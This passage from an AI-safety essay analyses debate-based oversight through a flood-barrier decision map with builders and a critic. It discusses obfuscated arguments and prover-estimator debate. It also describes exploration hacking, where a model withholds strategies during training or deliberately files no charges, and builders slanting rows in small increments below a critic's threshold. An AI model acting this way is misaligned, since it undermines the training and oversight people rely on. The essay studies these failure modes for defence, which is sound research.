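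Competition can make up for a less sophisticated decision-maker. Suppose that whenever the city is about to choose something other than what it would choose with full information, some informed party prefers the full-information choice. That party will reveal whatever facts lead the city to that choice. For example, if the payments are better but the city is leaning towards the barrier, an advocate for moving who knows about upkeep will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts note that competition alone is not generally enough if the parties' interests don't conflict in this way.

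*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) instead explains why an organisation would employ two biased advocates rather than one neutral investigator. In a simplified version of the argument, evidence may exist for the barrier, for moving, or for both. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. The city chooses an option only if it gets evidence for that option alone, and otherwise changes nothing. The employer can base payment only on the city's decision.

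A neutral investigator earns w when the city chooses either option. Searching one side gives the investigator a 30% chance of being paid. Searching both raises that chance only to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search adds 0.12w to the investigator's expected pay and costs 1, so the investigator will do it only if w is at least 8.33. At w = 8.33, the employer pays an average of 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5 for searches that cost 2.

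With two advocates, each earns w only when the city chooses their side. If both search, this happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time for each advocate. A payment of 4.76 is enough to get each advocate to search, and the employer pays 2 on average, which is what the two searches cost. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

Asking builders to look for faults in their own map creates a similar conflict, because finding faults can undo what they gained by building it. This is a good argument for a separate critic, but it is weaker than it looks because the hybrid rewards critics for the charges they win, not for the city's decision. If an employer can pay directly for evidence, an agent who finds evidence on both sides earns two payments instead of none. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows payment for information as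 well as for the decision, and still finds that biased agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

However, the old problem returns if the critic's reward depends on the net change in the judge's belief, because two omissions that favour opposite sides then cancel out.

Several of these assumptions fail for maps:

| Assumption | In the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Anyone can verify reported evidence | True of upkeep costs and survey answers, false of weights |
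| The opponent knows what the other side is holding back | Often false, because the critic may never have thought of it |
| Someone prefers the full-information choice to every alternative | Only roughly: the critic prefers whatever wins charges |
| A searcher knows what to search for | True of errors in existing rows, false of considerations nobody has named |

The lack of an informed opponent weakens debate's honesty argument the most. Milgrom and Roberts' advocate for moving already knows about upkeep and only has to decide whether to mention it. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates don't know what they will find, but they know which option they are looking for evidence about. A critic looking for omissions starts with neither kind of knowledge. It is easier to give the critic an incentive to report upkeep than to make sure it thinks of upkeep.

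### The missing rival map

In a full debate, each side argues its own case. Barnes and colleagues began requiring this after seeing honest debaters struggle when they could only attack. In their revised format, both debaters made a constructive argument at the same time, and each could object to the other's. The critic of a map only objects and never has to say what a good map would look like, so nobody can ask what its own map would have left out.

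The builders will contest a charge that hurts them, but they have no incentive to point out omissions the critic has missed. Suppose the builders know that the barrier would push floodwater into the next district, and they leave this effect off the map. If the critic also misses it, only the builders could correct the critic, and they would lose by doing so. A rival team with its own map could include the floodwater and use it to win a charge.

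An easy remedy is to let the builders file the same three kinds of charge against the critic's corrections. For example, they could earn a reward for charging the critic's row on upkeep with misrepresentation because it ignores discounting. This makes the critic more careful about what it proposes, but does nothing about faults the critic hasn't mentioned.

Adding a second critic restores more of the argument. This critic could read the map and the first critic's charges, then look for material faults that the first critic had not reported. For each one it found, it would gain reward and the first critic would lose reward. However, the two critics would no longer be searching separately, so the designer couldn't use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remain. Nobody would check for the second critic's omissions, either, unless there were a third critic.

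The most complete remedy is to have two teams write maps separately and then file charges against each other. If a team thinks of a given consideration half the time, then with one team and a critic who finds 37% of gaps, the consideration stays missing 0.5 × 0.63 = 32% of the time. With two independent teams, both maps miss it 25% of the time, and a team that has it gains by pointing out that the other doesn't. The difference is not large, and it would shrink if the teams were copies of one model. Writing a second map also takes much more work than criticising the first, and someone would have to merge the maps.

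For most questions, a second critic is probably a better use of the money than rival maps. Rival maps seem worth the cost when the framing is in doubt. A second team might start with the option of protecting the centre and moving the outskirts, which a critic is less likely to raise after reading seven rows about two alternatives.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Only a few steps of such an argument are flawed, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

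Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its prime factors. An honest debater says that it has factors and cites a mathematical test that proves it. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X, so it has none. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the debate moves to either half, the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way.

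Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, but they worried that human debaters could do something similar with ordinary physics questions. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer. If a debater defends a wrong answer with ten such subclaims, about five will be false, but even the debater won't know which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws.

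Part of the problem applies directly to maps. When the critic accuses the builders of omitting upkeep, they could use a long calculation to argue that the insurance, tax and maintenance figures in the city's budget already include it. If the calculation has an error that nobody can find, the judge may reject a correct accusation. A length limit on replies helps, but it also rules out some honest calculations.

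The comparison with obfuscated arguments is less exact for the omission itself. A critic may suspect that a map is incomplete without knowing what is missing, much as the honest debater knows there is a flaw somewhere. But omissions are worse in one respect. A patient enough judge could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument by checking every step, while checking every row of a map would never reveal a consideration that isn't there.

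They are milder in another respect, because a map with a missing row may still be mostly useful, whereas one false step can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. How much a missing row matters depends on how close the decision is. With upkeep included, the two options' costs are so close that an error of less than 5% in the barrier's cost could reverse row 3. A map that depended heavily on row 3 would be about as fragile as a chain of reasoning.

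### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way round the problem. Their protocol gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks the argument for its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
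4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it.

At each level, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger. The estimator loses the same amount. The estimator therefore only has to assign each subclaim a reasonable probability, and never has to locate a flaw.

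Suppose the builders defend their map with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The critic, acting as estimator, gives each a 90% chance of being true. The builders pick one at random and claim that 90% is too low. They have a 90% chance of picking a true subclaim and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of picking the false one and losing 0.9. Their average gain is zero, so obfuscation gives them no advantage.

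Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let k be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. An honest prover who can answer all the subclaims, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(k+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to at most

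P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(k+1) + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. Together, these mean that a prover earns most by being right.

An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so that argument is stable with ρ = 4. A mathematical proof with a hundred essential steps is much less stable. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

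The protocol can't distinguish an honest unstable argument from a dishonest one, so it rejects both. This is cautious, but a city may have no stable argument for either option when their costs are within 5% of each other. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the right answers, so nobody could use it as a training method. The limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

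The protocol suits charges of misrepresentation fairly well, since a row's content can usually be broken down into claims that someone can check. Stability is also useful for weights. Checking for it amounts to testing whether a range of weights changes the conclusion, and lets a reader ignore disputes that don't affect that conclusion.

Debate's honesty argument doesn't carry over to omissions. Suppose the critic says there is a 40% chance that something material about costs is missing, and the builders answer that 40% is too high. Debate is supposed to narrow the dispute until a person can judge it. But "nothing about costs is missing" divides into "nothing about building costs is missing", "nothing about upkeep is missing" and so on, and a person can't confirm any of these by looking. The list of narrower claims may also be incomplete.

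Part of the idea could still help during training, because when a program has deleted a known row, the designer can check the critic's probabilities against the deletion. A critic that gave a 40% chance to a missing cost could then score higher than one that gave 10%, even if neither could name the cost as upkeep. This would reward justified suspicion, which charges alone do not. Readers might also find it useful to know which part of a map the critic rates most likely to be incomplete.

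### What debate itself still has to assume

The hybrid can't restore more than debate had in the first place. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI system trained by debate to do AI research inside a company. The sketch rests on these claims:

- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy.
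- At that point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the share of errors from rising.
- That share is too small for the errors to add up to a disaster.

UK AISI says nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it would prefer people not know about. The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. UK AISI doesn't know how to get a reliable one.

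A critic of maps could have the same problem. If it never files charges about renters, it never learns that such charges earn rewards, and the builders never learn to include renters. This could happen by accident or by design, and the critic would look like one with nothing left to find. One of UK AISI's early ideas seems easy to adapt. The designer stops training the builders but keeps training the critic, with extra pressure to find new charges. If the builders' reward then falls sharply, the critic had been missing charges. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the critic had already tried most of the charges it could file.

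Debate also needs good human judgement. UK AISI expects random errors by judges to average out over training, but not systematic ones. Partly for this reason, it restricts the sketch to technical questions and excludes those that involve value judgements, for which maps seem most useful. The judge's task is easier in the hybrid, because they rule on single charges and don't choose between the barrier and the payments. But a judge who consistently thinks renters' interests are unimportant will reject every charge about them, and the critic will learn not to make any.

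The sketch also assumes that a small number of errors cannot do serious harm. That may be true of a research assistant that answers thousands of minor questions. But a city builds a flood barrier once, and one missing consideration may make the decision to build it wrong, so a low average error rate is much less reassuring.

By UK AISI's standard, debate succeeds if it gives roughly the same answers as a process that explores every argument and counterargument and has people judge each path. That process would be far too much work to carry out. The corresponding ideal for a map would be a list of every material consideration, but readers with different values would disagree about which considerations are material. So it isn't entirely clear what the hybrid should approximate on a value question.

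### Better maps, or maps that look audited

The best argument for the hybrid is that it improves on the realistic alternative, which is builders with no critic. Adding a critic means that someone gains by mentioning upkeep, when otherwise nobody would. A critic that finds only a quarter of the material omissions still removes that quarter, and it should also catch most of the misrepresented rows. The incentive to omit also weakens somewhat at any detection rate, as long as the critic accuses bad maps more often than good ones.

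The critic is worth having even if it guarantees nothing. A map with known weaknesses and a list of alleged omissions gives readers more to work with than even a perfect debate, which would give them only a winner.

The objection is that readers may take the list of charges as a sign that someone has checked the whole map. A map with four charges, a reply to each and a judge's ruling looks like an audited document. How much should an audit of this kind reassure a reader? Suppose there is a 50% chance that a map has a material omission, and the critic reports none. With the single-call method's clinical rates, the chance falls to

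0.5 × 0.631 / (0.5 × 0.631 + 0.5 × 0.938) = 40%

With the pipeline's rates, it falls to 44%. A reader who lowered their estimate from 50% to 10% because the critic found nothing would be badly misled, even though the critic had worked as intended and nobody had lied.

A critic can leave readers worse off by making them less careful. Suppose a reader who knows that nobody has checked a map would notice 40% of its material omissions and miss 60%. If a critic finds 25% of them and the reassured reader notices only 10% of the rest, together they miss 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 68%. This critic does harm whenever the reader notices less than 20% of the omissions it leaves. For a critic that finds 37%, the threshold is about 5%, so better critics make this harm much less likely.

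The figures for the reader are invented, but there is some reason to worry. When Elasky and colleagues gave language-model judges a critic that was no better than they were, the judges did far less checking of their own, though people may behave differently.

Builders can also slant a map through changes too small for a critic to challenge successfully. Holland and colleagues study a mathematical model of debate in which a debater reports many probabilities and the judge accepts any report close enough to the truth. The debater can therefore bias every report slightly without losing. Each change has little effect, but the total effect can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. On the flood map, the builders could bias each of the seven rows enough to shift support for the barrier by 2 points. If the critic is rewarded only for catching shifts of at least 3 points, it has no reason to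 object to any of them, and support moves by about 14 points.

Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together, so that small errors in the same direction become visible. The critic could similarly bring one charge against a group of rows and be rewarded according to their combined effect. This would make slanting harder, but the judge would have to rule on seven small matters of wording and weight at once.

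The objection seems strongest for omissions that no source mentions, where the critic is weakest and readers have the most to contribute. It is fairly weak for misrepresented rows, because the critic does most of the checking that readers assume it does. The designer could reduce the false assurance by printing the critic's measured performance beside its charges, such as "this critic found 4 of 10 considerations we removed from similar maps", and by listing the kinds of omission it has never been tested on.

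Researchers could measure whether that would be enough. They could remove a material consideration from a map that the critic has passed, then give the map to three groups of readers. The first group would get no record of charges, the second would get the record, and the third would get both the record and the critic's success rate. If readers with the record notice the omission less often than readers without it, the critic has to find enough omissions to make up for the extra ones those readers miss.
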